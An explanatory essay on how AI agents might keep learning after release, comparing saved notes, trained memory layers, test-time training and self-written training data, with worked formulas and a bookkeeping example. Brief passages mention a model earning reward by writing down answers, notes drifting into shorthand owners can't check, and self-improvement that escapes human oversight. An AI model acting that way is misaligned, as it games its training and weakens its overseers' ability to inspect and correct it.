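500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

A model that writes 1,000 tokens of notes a day would take 500 days to fill a 500,000-token context window. By then the developer will probably have released a better model, which can use the file and shorten it. A bookkeeper learns a lot in her first month, but probably doesn't learn several pages of new facts every working day for years.

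### Training models to write for their successors

Part of the reason current notes are poor may be that models have had little practice at writing them. A laboratory could train this skill with reinforcement learning. When a model finishes a task, the laboratory would hold back the reward and have the model write its notes first. It would then give the notes to fresh copies of the model, set them further tasks, and reward the notes by how well the copies did. A simple version of the reward is

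R = (1/n) Σᵢ Sᵢ(m) − λ|m|

where m is the notes, Sᵢ(m) is the score of a fresh copy with those notes on the i-th later task, |m| is the length of the notes, and λ sets the penalty for length. Without the penalty, the notes would grow until they no longer fitted into the context.

Most of the later tasks should resemble the first without repeating it, as closing April's books resembles closing March's, so that the model learns to write down what carries over. If the copies mostly repeated the original task, the model could earn its reward by writing down the answer. Some later tasks should be unrelated to the first, so that the copies learn to ignore irrelevant notes, which would solve the fruit-fly problem.

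The method fits easily into the way laboratories already train models, but it has drawbacks. Scoring one set of notes means running several more tasks, so if each task takes hours, the feedback does too. The length penalty may also push models towards a dense shorthand that people can't read, which would make it harder for owners to correct their agents' notes.

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) tests a method that improves the text in a model's context while also training its weights. On reasoning tasks, the method needed as little as a third of the training that reinforcement learning on the weights alone required. This evidence is early, and because the method still trains the weights, it is better evidence that the two kinds of learning work well together than that improving the text is enough by itself.

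### What never gets written down

Patel's saxophone example was about skill that nobody can put into words. Pathways AI makes the same objection, citing research on tacit knowledge, the things experts know how to do but can't fully explain. Even long, carefully structured interviews usually fail to get most of it into text. An experienced bookkeeper might sense that an invoice is wrong before she can say why, and an agent can't learn her rule from notes if she can't write it down.

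Mowshowitz's best answer to Patel, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), was to store examples. Patel could keep the essay paragraphs he had rewritten and load them at the start of every session. The model can pick up his style from these passages, so nobody has to describe it. Patel's own experience suggests this could work, and the wholesaler could do the same with a year of corrected entries.

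The answer is weaker where a skill comes from practice and feedback. Mowshowitz said that with enough work he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone essentially perfectly, which would satisfy anyone who only wanted the music. But someone has to do that work for each new skill, which raises the same cost problem as the biologist's slides.

Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* suggests that developers could train the contents of a key-value cache directly instead of storing text, leaving the model's weights fixed. The model would load the cache as a dense record of earlier experience, which might hold tacit knowledge that a written note can't. However, nobody could read the cache to check it, and it would be tied to one model, because another model's layers would use the numbers differently. People can read notes and move them between models,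 and those are two of the main reasons for preferring them.

### Lost details and facts that depend on each other

Summaries lose things, and the losses add up when an agent summarises its own summaries. If each compaction keeps 90 per cent of the details that will matter later, then after ten of them the agent has

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent

Patel's lost optimisation was a small case of this. Mowshowitz, who had run into the same problem, suggested writing the reason for the change as a comment in the code, where the model would see it before editing that line. He didn't yet know whether this worked. A bookkeeping agent could likewise put its reasons in the memo field of each entry. The harness can also keep the full record on disk and treat the summary as a guide to it, so that a detail missing from the summary can still be recovered if the agent detects that something is missing.

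Keeping everything in the context window avoids summaries, but the model then has to use a very long text well. In Chroma's *Drew Breunig on the Origins of Context Engineering*, Breunig recalls a technical paper that promoted a million-token window but reported in an appendix that an agent's work went wrong once the context passed 200,000 tokens. Chroma sells search software for AI systems, so it has a commercial reason to favor this story. But when Patel raised the same complaint with Amodei, Amodei didn't deny it. He said that quality can drop when a company trains a model on short contexts and then sells it with longer ones. If that is the cause, more training on long texts should help, though it would make training more expensive.

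Finding one fact in a long text is also much easier than combining many. To enter April's freight cost correctly, an agent might need the haulier's contract, an email changing the rates, a credit for damaged goods, the January policy on estimates and the entry it posted in March. Each is useless or misleading without the others. If a task depends on ten facts and the model handles each correctly 95 per cent of the time, it gets all ten right about 60 per cent of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Similarity search can make this worse, because it scores each passage separately and the connection between two passages may not be stated in either.

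Epoch AI replies that an agent could work out the connections while it is idle instead of in the middle of a task. It could go over recent work, relate new facts to old ones and write down the results, an idea known as sleep-time compute. The agent would work out how to treat this haulier's bills once, overnight, and later sessions would load only the conclusion. The idea is plausible, and reinforcement learning has already made models better at using their contexts. But there isn't yet much reason for confidence in elaborate memory systems, and Snorkel AI reports that plain in-context learning still beat them in one recent set of tests.

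### Whether the agent itself improves

All these replies concern getting the right information into the model's context. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, argue that researchers think too much about managing context and preventing forgetting, when what matters is that a model becomes more competent as the world changes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* similarly complains that nothing carries what a model learns in its context into its weights.

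Mowshowitz and Hammond would answer that the next model release will supply the missing competence. The notes hold what is specific to the wholesaler, and every few months a better model reads them. This answer is strong if laboratories keep up that pace but weak if progress stalls, which is the case Patel had in mind when he disagreed with Bricken. A new release also improves mostly at what the laboratory trained it on, so the wholesaler's agent might get better at accounting in general but no better at judging which of the wholesaler's customers will pay late.

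Keeping each customer's lessons in notes is clearly cheaper than giving each customer a separate set of weights. A chip runs a model efficiently only when it serves many requests at once with the same weights. In his August 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel cited a rough estimate that this takes more than 2,400 simultaneous sequences for DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model. A small wholesaler with its own full set of weights would never have close to that many, whereas customers who keep their lessons in text can all share one model. Small add-on sets of weights for each customer would reduce the cost difference.

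Text files are also easy to move, which would weaken the hold that Patel expects AI companies to gain over their customers. If most of what an agent has learned is in a folder of readable notes, its owner can give the folder to a rival company's model and lose much less by switching.

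## The case that memory is not the main obstacle

More memory helps an agent only if the agent stores things worth keeping. Some researchers think agents fail mainly because they can't tell good work from bad and learn too little from each correction. Others think even an agent that learned very well would be adopted slowly, because firms and laws take a long time to change.

### Agents that cannot mark their own work

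Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made the technical version of this case in a long reply to Patel's June 2025 essay. He agreed that learning on the job was very useful, but thought something else was holding models back on many useful tasks, and probably most. In programming, agents at the time couldn't match what a person could do in three hours, even though a task that short gives an agent little time to forget anything. He attributed their failure to general confusion and to being bad at working as agents.

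Greenblatt sees two weaknesses in how models learn: they misjudge their own work (poor self-verification), and they improve little from each piece of feedback (low sample efficiency).

Suppose the wholesaler's agent enters the haulier's invoice in March without cancelling February's estimate. The freight cost is then in the books twice. Debits still equal credits and the books still match the bank balance, so the agent's checks pass. It saves these steps as a note on how to handle late freight bills, and in April it follows the note and repeats the mistake.

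Let p be the share of the agent's work that is right, h the chance that it approves right work, and f the chance that it approves wrong work. If it saves a lesson whenever it approves, the share of saved lessons that come from right work is

ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.7, h = 0.9 and f = 0.5, this comes to about 81 per cent. Reducing f to 0.1 raises it to 95 per cent. These values are invented, but the formula doesn't include the size of the store, so an agent with ten times the space would keep ten times as many wrong lessons.

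Training on its own verdicts could make the agent a worse judge. If entries with a confident explanation usually pass the agent's check, training would reinforce confident explanations whether or not the entries were right, and f would rise.

Outside checks can help. Mowshowitz argued that a developer can split tax return work into small pieces that are each easy to verify. A rule that flags any estimate still open after the invoice arrives would catch the duplicate freight cost. But somebody has to think of that rule, and there is no similar rule for judging whether a podcast clip is dull.

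Sample efficiency matters most when feedback is rare. If the owner corrects one freight entry a month, an agent that needs fifty corrections will take more than four years to learn. Memory helps, since the agent can reread a saved correction, but it still has to recognise that the same correction applies to a customs broker who also bills late.

Greenblatt used a rough calculation to show how large the gap with people must be. He put the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations and expected companies to train models with 10²⁷ before long:

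10²⁷ / (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300 lifetimes

If models learned as efficiently as the best people and used about as much computation as a brain, existing computers would be enough to produce vastly superhuman systems. No such systems exist, so models must either learn less from each example or need much more computation to learn as much. If they need more computation, learning on the job might be possible but expensive, which would slow the rapid rise to superintelligence that Patel imagined.

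When a reader asked for the best evidence that sample efficiency was improving, Greenblatt conceded there wasn't great public evidence of recent gains in reinforcement learning algorithms. He inferred the gains from companies' strong incentives and from the long record of efficiency gains in other training.

He also expects companies to work around poor sample efficiency. They can build many practice environments, spend more computation where feedback is scarce, and train once for many customers. Fifty wholesalers that each make one correction a month would supply all fifty corrections within a month. Pooling corrections only works for lessons the wholesalers share, the same limit Patel found in training skills in advance.

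Another reader objected that tests of programming agents may understate the importance of memory. If the relevant files all fit in the context window, an agent with no long-term memory is at little disadvantage. Fixing a bug in a large codebase might take an experienced engineer an hour, but only because she already knows the code. Greenblatt's three-hour comparison shows that agents had other problems, but it can't show that memory would matter little on work that depends on months of experience.

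### Learning a codebase in an hour

Agents have improved a lot since then. In an August 2026 debate with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ryan Greenblatt*), Greenblatt estimated that an agent could study an unfamiliar codebase for an hour and understand it about as well as someone who had worked on it for a few weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, might have matched the understanding a person gains in a day. After the first hour, the agent's understanding levels off well below that of someone who has spent two years on the project.

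These are one researcher's impressions, but they support both sides. Models became much faster at picking up context while their weights stayed fixed during use, as someone who doubts that memory is important would expect. But they still lack the two years of experience that Patel cares about.

Greenblatt thinks more training could close much of this gap. A company could train a model in a huge variety of environments where it must work out what is going on, learn quickly from feedback and avoid mistakes that leave it worse off. The model might then be able to learn an engineer's job at a chipmaker such as TSMC through something like a scaled-up version of in-context learning.

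Patel doubted that skills from checkable tasks would carry over to work such as persuading a president. He said that a bright graduate put in charge of negotiations with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt replied that a fast learner with time to prepare and practise would do pretty well, because most fields are fairly shallow. He also found it hard to think of any field, even one with results that are hard to check, in which models hadn't improved greatly since GPT-4. Patel called the disagreement an empirical question, and neither man had a measurement that would settle it.

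Greenblatt said that how soon AI could replace Patel's video editors depended heavily on how much effort companies put into making models understand video. Remembering what audiences liked won't make a model a good editor if it can't follow what is happening on screen.

### Why better models might change work slowly

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, made the institutional case in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. The keynote built on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay he wrote with Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread as electricity did, transforming the economy over decades while people keep control of it. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk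 objected that a change as large as electricity seems abnormal even if it takes decades. The word is confusing, but the argument is mainly about the speed of change.

Narayanan divides AI development and adoption into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn to work with the products, and organisations then restructure to get the full benefit. He expects the last stage to take decades and says it hasn't really started, even in software engineering.

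Narayanan thinks companies hoping to drop an AI agent into an employee's place are repeating a mistake factory owners made with electricity. The owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and left the rest of the factory alone, which didn't work well. It took 40 years to develop a layout that exploited electricity's main advantage, that power could go wherever a machine needed it. Factories then reorganised around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired workers.

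He also offers evidence about reliability, the concern that people deploying AI cite most. The benchmarks his team examined don't show whether an agent that scores 70 per cent always succeeds on the same 70 per cent of tasks or fails unpredictably 30 per cent of the time on any task. A firm could give the first kind of agent the tasks it reliably completes, but the second kind would be nearly useless without supervision.

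His team measured agents' consistency, robustness to small changes in the environment, calibration (whether an agent can look back at its work and tell if it succeeded) and how much damage their failures cause. Across models that three companies released over about 24 months, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Calibration is close to Greenblatt's self-verification, so this result somewhat supports the technical version too. However, the talk includes only a range for reliability as a whole, with no separate figure for calibration.

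Narayanan says that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running without human supervision. An agent would need all three to close the wholesaler's books alone and handle whatever else comes up.

Even a reliable agent might speed up only part of a job. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering a result that someone understands well enough to answer for. He puts execution at perhaps a third of the work. If s is the share of a job that AI speeds up and k is how many times faster that share becomes, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

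1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If execution is a third of the work (s = 1/3) and becomes ten times faster (k = 10), the work as a whole becomes about 1.43 times faster. Even instant execution would only raise that to 1.5. Narayanan thinks the other two parts of the work may be growing, which would reduce the gain.

He concludes that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. The remaining barriers include reliability, connections to existing systems, professional knowledge that models can't yet use, and regulation. He thinks firms and governments will gradually overcome them even if models stop improving. On that point he is more optimistic than Patel, who expects current models to automate less than a quarter of white-collar employment.

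### The exception for a discontinuity

Narayanan says his framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that then do the same. He takes this possibility seriously but doesn't think it would immediately put people out of work.

Recursive self-improvement could mean an automated search through small changes to a model's design, or a system that replaces the creativity of all the world's AI researchers. Narayanan thinks that near-term self-improvement could greatly increase speed and efficiency, which are easy to measure, but he expects less progress on creativity. Some limits outside the laboratory would also remain. Clinical trials of a new medicine, for example, often take 10 to 15 years. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* also separates faster progress in models from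 effects on the economy, and suggests that better capabilities may remove fewer of the barriers to deployment than people often assume.

Narayanan sums up this part of the keynote by saying there is "no world" in which a company's decision in a laboratory puts everyone out of work. That claim is stronger than his argument supports, because he has already accepted that a discontinuity could make the framework wrong.

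Narayanan was more precise in a later note about Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI now carries out. He predicted that automating even 100 per cent of the tasks in most cognitive jobs would not bring a discontinuity, because people would still do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He thought this could change with "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which AI improves itself in a closed loop without enough points for human oversight.

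Patel's argument also challenges Narayanan's most strongly on the work in between. The wholesaler's bookkeeper might know to ring the haulier before the year-end, although nobody listed it as one of her tasks. An agent that learned on the job might pick this up as she did. Better learning could reduce two of Narayanan's barriers, unreliability and missing professional knowledge, but it would help less with old software and almost not at all with the law. The history of electricity is only partly relevant here, because a generator couldn't learn how the factory worked, as such an agent might.

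### Whether slow adoption is an excuse

In his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) essay, Patel said the largest American companies were holding back because it was hard to get humanlike labour out of the models, not because their management was "too stodgy". By December, he was calling it "cope" to blame slow adoption, which he thinks people do to avoid admitting that models lack important abilities.

Patel quoted Steven Byrnes, who asked how skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants manage to integrate into the economy immediately. Byrnes said that however they do it, AGI will be able to do it too. Patel added that AI should be easier to integrate than a person, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes and share what its other copies had learned. He also said that employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, but that once they had vetted a model, they could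 start as many copies as they liked.

The argument depends on the assumption that a worker with enough ability gets into a firm quickly. But besides being able to learn, an immigrant bookkeeper with a work permit can sign an employment contract, and she can lose her job or her reputation if she steals from the business. The owner knows how to hire her, using references, a trial period and an ordinary payroll. With an agent, the owner would have to decide who gives it access to the bank account, who checks its work and who pays for its mistakes.

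"Immediately" is also too strong. A foreign surgeon may be as skilled on the day she arrives as she was at home, but she usually can't operate until a licensing body approves her. That delay isn't evidence that she lacks skill.

Still, other people could supply much of what the agent lacks. The wholesaler's outside accountants could run the agent, sign off its work and insure themselves against its errors. Entrepreneurs could start new accountancy firms around agents, with no old habits to change. If agents were as good as bookkeepers and much cheaper, those firms should grow quickly, at least where the law allows it. This makes it hard to blame slow adoption mainly on the habits of existing companies.

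Patel's point about vetting is weaker for current models. If an agent fails unpredictably, testing one copy doesn't show that the next run will go well. He also argues that companies would pay trillions of dollars a year for models as capable as workers. But low revenue doesn't prove that models are less capable than workers, because slow adoption would also keep revenue low.

Byrnes was writing about AGI, and the analogy is more convincing for AGI than for the agents firms can buy now. Even if Patel is right that today's agents lack an important ability, that ability could be checking their own work rather than memory.

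### Changing only the memory

A trial could separate these explanations by varying only the agents' memory. Two groups of similar wholesalers would use the same model, tools and supervision. One group's agents would keep what they learned, while the other group's would lose it at the end of each month. After a year, researchers would compare the agents' error rates and how much work the owners were handing over without checking.

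| Main obstacle | Performance when memory improves | Adoption when memory improves |
|---|---|---|
| No learning on the job | Keeps rising over the year | Rises soon afterwards |
| Poor self-verification or sample efficiency | Changes little, or falls as wrong lessons build up | Changes little |
| Institutions | May rise a good deal | Changes little for years |

An accountant could mark every entry for half the firms in each group to tell the two technical weaknesses apart. If memory helped only at those firms, the likely obstacle would be the agents' difficulty in checking their own work. If memory did little even there, the agents would probably be learning too little from each correction.

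Ordinary product releases can't provide this evidence, because a company usually improves the model, its tools and its memory together. The trial would also need to include some agents whose weights keep changing as they work, because Patel could fairly object that a better notes file isn't what he means by learning on the job.

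## Whether a model's weights can keep learning after release

A company can change a model's weights at any time after release by training the model further. It is harder to do this repeatedly, on small amounts of new material, without damaging what the model has already learned. Researchers have found several ways to limit the damage, but they have mostly tested them on models much smaller than the ones companies sell.

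### How learning one thing erases another

In each training step, called a gradient step, software measures the model's error on an example, works out which way to move each weight to reduce that error, and moves all the weights a little. Catastrophic forgetting happens because the step accounts only for the current example.

A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. This one predicts how many weeks late a haulier's bill will arrive:

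prediction = w₁ × (1 for every haulier) + w₂ × (1 if the haulier is foreign)

Task A is to predict how late bills from foreign hauliers will be, and they come two weeks late. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, the model gets this right. Task B is to predict the same for local hauliers, whose bills come on time. The model predicts that these will be one week late, so it is off by 1.

If the error measure is ½(prediction − truth)², a gradient step of size 0.5 on task B changes the first weight to

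w₁ = 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

It doesn't change w₂, because w₂ doesn't affect predictions for local hauliers. The model's error on task B is now only half a week. But task A also relied on w₁, so the prediction for foreign hauliers has dropped from two weeks to one and a half. Further steps on task B would bring w₁ to 0 and the prediction for foreign hauliers to one week.

With w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2, the model would get every bill right on both tasks, but nothing in the training on task B raises w₂. A language model has billions of weights, and its abilities share them in much the same way. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) call this sharing the fundamental problem in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*.

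### What the older remedies cost

The most popular remedy is replay, which mixes old examples in with the new ones. If the two-weight model trains on foreign and local hauliers together, it finds the solution that fits both. But the pile of old examples keeps growing. A model trained every month on all its records so far would process 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 months of records in its first year. Developers can replay a sample instead, but then they have to decide what the model can safely forget. A wholesaler training a bought-in model would also have no copy of the data from which the model learned English and accounting.

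Another remedy is to penalise changes to weights that mattered before. Elastic Weight Consolidation, a method from 2017, trains on task B with an extra term:

L = L_B + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the old value of a weight, Fᵢ measures how much task A depended on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the haulier example both weights matter equally to task A, so F is 1 for each. With λ = 1, training settles at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1, which leaves the model half a week off on both tasks. With a larger λ, the model would retain more of task A but learn less of task B. No value of λ leads to the solution that fits both tasks, because the penalty pulls each weight separately towards its old value.

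Developers can also freeze the old weights and add new ones for each task. This preserves the old knowledge, but the model grows with every task, and the system has to choose the right added weights for each request.

### Small add-on weights for each customer

The usual way to give a user or a firm its own version of a model is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a large grid of weights W fixed and adds the product of two thin grids:

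W′ = W + BA

Training changes only A and B. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million weights. With a thickness of 16, A and B together hold about 262,000, or 0.4 per cent as many. A firm could store its own A and B, and switch them off to restore the original model.

Lin and colleagues tested how much a model forgets this way by teaching 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion weights. Each training batch consisted of paraphrases of a single fact. The model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions, fell by 89 per cent after training that changed all the weights and by 71 per cent after training with LoRA.

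The LoRA add-on left the original weights intact, but a customer would use the model with the add-on switched on, and that model had lost most of its score. The test was severe, since real training would use more varied material. When the researchers trained models on many rewritten versions of Wikipedia passages, the models learned much better with both methods but still forgot.

### Changing only the weights a fact needs

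Lin and colleagues got a better result with sparse updates, which change only a tiny part of the model for each fact. They replaced one of the model's 22 feedforward layers, which hold much of a model's stored knowledge, with a memory layer. The memory layer is a table of a million slots, each holding a list of trainable numbers, and the model looks up only a few slots for each token.

Some slots help with almost any text, so overwriting them would do wide damage. The method therefore looks for slots that the new fact uses heavily and ordinary text seldom uses. It scores each slot i by

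score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] × log[(N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1)]

where c(i) counts how often the new material used the slot, N is the number of batches of ordinary text in a comparison set, and nᵢ is how many of those batches used the slot. In the experiment N was 1,000. A slot with 1 per cent of the new lookups that appears in 9 ordinary batches scores about 0.046. A slot with 5 per cent of the lookups that appears in 990 ordinary batches scores about 0.0005, so the method leaves it alone.

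Training then changes the values V in the highest-scoring slots and nothing else:

Vᵢ ← Vᵢ − η ∂L/∂Vᵢ

where η is the step size and L is the error on the new fact. Changing 500 slots at a time was enough. The model learned at least as many of the facts as with the other methods, and its NaturalQuestions score fell by only 11 per cent. Part of the advantage came from a different training algorithm that suited the sparse method, but it also forgot less when all the methods used the same one.

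Lin and colleagues built the memory layer in from the start of training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to models that were already trained and again found little forgetting, while changing all the weights badly damaged the models' reasoning on maths problems. Adding the layers later is more practical because a company could use a model it already has.

Both studies mainly test whether a model can recall facts. A skill such as a bookkeeper's sense that an invoice looks wrong may not fit in a few hundred slots. If the 11 per cent loss after 1,000 facts recurred with each further thousand, the model would keep only about a third of its original score after 10,000.

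### Learning while reading

Test-time training updates the weights while the model reads. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, have the model predict each token of a text it has been given, compare its predictions with the actual tokens, and take a gradient step after every batch of b tokens:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η (1/b) Σₜ ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁)

Here ℓₜ is the error on token t, and the sum runs over the batch. With batches of about 1,000 tokens, a text of 128,000 tokens produces roughly 128 updates. The model can directly access only the last 8,000 tokens or so, so anything it keeps from earlier text has to be in the weights.

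Switching on these updates in an ordinary model helps very little. The researchers instead run the whole procedure on practice texts and adjust the starting weights so that the model does well after the updates. To limit forgetting, they update feedforward layers only in the last quarter of the network, and give each block there a second, fixed layer to hold older knowledge. Adding parameters is an old remedy for forgetting, but they shrank the other layers to keep the model the same size.

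In models with 3 billion weights, trained on 164 billion tokens, the method made as good use of longer texts as a model that attends to every earlier token. At 128,000 tokens, it was also 2.7 times faster. The method is a promising way to deal with the growing cache that makes long contexts expensive to run.

Test-time training is weaker evidence of lasting memory. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) classifies it as a form of in-context learning, because the model loses what it learned when the context is removed. A developer could save the updated weights, but the main experiment measured how well the model predicted the rest of the same text. It didn't test whether a model updated on a company's March accounts would be better at closing its April accounts.

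### Weights that change at different speeds

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz and colleagues, most of them at Google, set out a design meant to make such learning last. A standard language model works at two extremes, since attention adapts to every new token and the feedforward layers never change after training. They propose a chain of feedforward blocks that update at different intervals. Each block has its own interval C, and once every C tokens it changes by

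θ ← θ − Σₜ ηₜ g(θ; xₜ)

where the sum runs over the last C tokens and g is the correction each token calls for. Between updates the block stays as it is.

If an agent processes 200,000 tokens a day, a block that updates every 1,000 tokens (C = 1,000) would update about 200 times a day, and one with C = 1,000,000 would update once every five days. The fast block could learn the details of this week's close, while the slow block kept what stays true from month to month. If the fast block loses something, the slow block may still have it, and training can pass it back to the fast block.

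The researchers built a model called Hope on this plan. They tested it on tasks that included learning a new language, answering questions about new documents and finding information in long texts, and they call the results promising. They also show how a developer could start the blocks from an existing model's weights instead of training a new model from scratch.

The design should slow forgetting, but it probably could not prevent it entirely. If the wholesaler used only local hauliers for a year, the slow blocks would also train on a year of local bills. In one version of the design, the fast blocks reset to their starting values at the end of each context, so only the slower blocks could carry anything into the next session.

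### Models that write their own training material

A bookkeeping agent already has notes, and the obvious next step would be to train it on them. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, found that training on a text as it stands does almost nothing. Their system, SEAL, has the model rewrite the text first. It writes a "self-edit" (SE), usually a list of things that follow from the passage, and ordinary fine-tuning on that list updates the weights:

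θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

The researchers then use reinforcement learning to improve the rewriting. The model writes several self-edits for a passage, the researchers train a copy of the model on each and test it, and the model learns to write more like the self-edit whose copy scored highest.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. It had to answer questions about short passages without seeing them, and these are the percentages it got right:

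| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and its own list, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and its own list, after reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The researchers trained the model on all 200 passages in a single round. When they instead made one update after another, scores on the earlier passages gradually declined, though the model didn't collapse. SEAL has no mechanism to prevent forgetting, and a year of work would involve many updates in a row.

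The method is also slow to train. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires fine-tuning a model and then quizzing it. A round with 50 passages and five self-edits for each would take two to three hours if the tests ran one at a time. Each passage also needs questions with known answers, which ordinary work documents such as invoices don't come with. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions itself, but that would bring back the problem of models that can't judge their own work.

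### Notes by day, training by night

Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, argue that researchers should stop choosing between notes and weights. In their framework the agent learns quickly by storing experiences in a long-term memory and reading them back into its context. From time to time, when it has no other work, it goes over what it has stored and trains some of it into the core model. In the notation for updates used earlier, where θ stands for the weights and s for everything stored outside them, an ordinary working day is

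(θ, s) → (θ, s′)

and an occasional consolidation is

(θ, s′) → (θ′, s″)

The last term is s″ because the agent also deletes or compresses stored information it no longer needs. This is close to the sleep-like stage that Karpathy said models lack.

This division of labour makes sense because rare updates mean fewer occasions for forgetting, and a developer can test each one. The store holds details such as each supplier's habits, so the weights don't have to. Consolidation is meant to teach the core model the general lessons that many stored cases share.

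But this is a position paper, which proposes a plan for others to build and test. The plan still needs a way to update the weights without damage, and the paper warns that recent methods, including test-time training and sparse updates, remain prone to forgetting. Consolidation would also make a wrong lesson harder to correct, because a mistake in the weights is much harder to find than a mistaken note about freight bills, which an owner can delete.

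### A model that edited its own weights

On 16 November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues at the University of Illinois and five other American universities posted *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a preprint in which a model changed its weights without any training. They gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its weights and its graded answers to practice maths problems. The model could write code to change the weights and run itself up to 20 times per session to test the changes, but the software blocked it from using gradients.

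In an early session, the model compared its internal state on answers it finished with its state on answers that ran out of space. It found a direction u that separated the two and weakened that direction slightly in one layer:

W ← W − 0.05 uuᵀW

This raised its accuracy on 490 problems it had never seen from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent. The researchers then had the software test each edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. In eight sessions with this check, the model submitted an edit in three and withdrew from the other five. The best edit increased one setting by 0.5 in all 48 layers of one type and raised accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent.

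Most of the gain seems to come from the model finishing more of its answers. The share that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6 per cent before the best edit to 26.1 per cent after it. On one problem the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times. Fixing this is useful, but it doesn't add knowledge or teach the model a new kind of maths.

The preprint says that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the eight sessions, which makes the result sound more cumulative than it is. Every session started again from the original weights θ₀. The three submitted edits therefore produced

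θ₀ + Δ₁, θ₀ + Δ₂ and θ₀ + Δ₈

with gains over the original of 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, the first of them too small to distinguish from chance. Each new edit replaced the one before. The line rises because the edits happened to arrive in order of size, which three unrelated edits would do one time in six. Had session 8 come first, session 2 would have replaced it with a worse model.

For learning to accumulate, each session would have to start with the weights the last one left, improve them, and keep the earlier gains. Fan and colleagues leave such further rounds to future work. The edits might add up, or they might interfere with each other, especially since all three are meant to correct the same fault.

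The result also comes from one family of models. The versions with 4 and 9 billion weights broke themselves by making random changes, and the smallest made no edit. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), written by the outlet's automated newsroom, found no independent replication by 26 November. It also describes an experiment at MIT earlier that month in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited a small model and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. That model was prone to endless repetition, and Astra couldn't improve another small model that rarely repeated itself. So far, this kind of editing looks better at removing a specific fault than at teaching a model something new.

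### Whether forgetting is curable

Richard Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, thinks the field has made too much of catastrophic forgetting. According to Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he considers it "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

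The evidence Sutton cites is only partly about forgetting. He and his collaborators designed continual backprop mainly to address loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time gets worse at learning anything new. The algorithm keeps resetting a few units that contribute little, so the network always has some fresh capacity. An agent that learned for years would need something like this. But the haulier model forgot despite having enough capacity, because training on task B changed a weight that task A depended on. Sutton may be right that related ideas can protect such weights. A convincing test would train a large language model on a long series of jobs and check whether it kept its scores on the earlier ones.

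Sutton and Javed give a better reason to want such a model. They argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's picture of it will always be approximate and need constant updating. For example, more training before release can't prepare an agent for a warehouse that the wholesaler hasn't opened yet.

### Giving every customer its own weights

Even if models could learn without forgetting, AI companies would still face practical problems, including the cost of serving many different sets of weights. Few customers send enough requests to justify their own full copy of a model, but they can share one copy and each have a small set of add-on weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, a LoRA add-on of rank 16 on every large weight matrix has about 200 million weights and takes up 0.4 GB, compared with 140 GB for a full copy. Smaller add-ons cost less to serve but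 can learn less.

Privacy is harder to protect when a model stores what it learns in its weights rather than in notes. If an employee asks the wholesaler to delete her details, the owner can delete them from a notes file. To remove them from the weights with confidence, the developer would have to go back to a version from before the model saw them and repeat every later update without them. Replay makes this worse because it requires keeping old records to train on again. Pooling lessons from many customers in one model could also reveal one firm's prices to a competitor.

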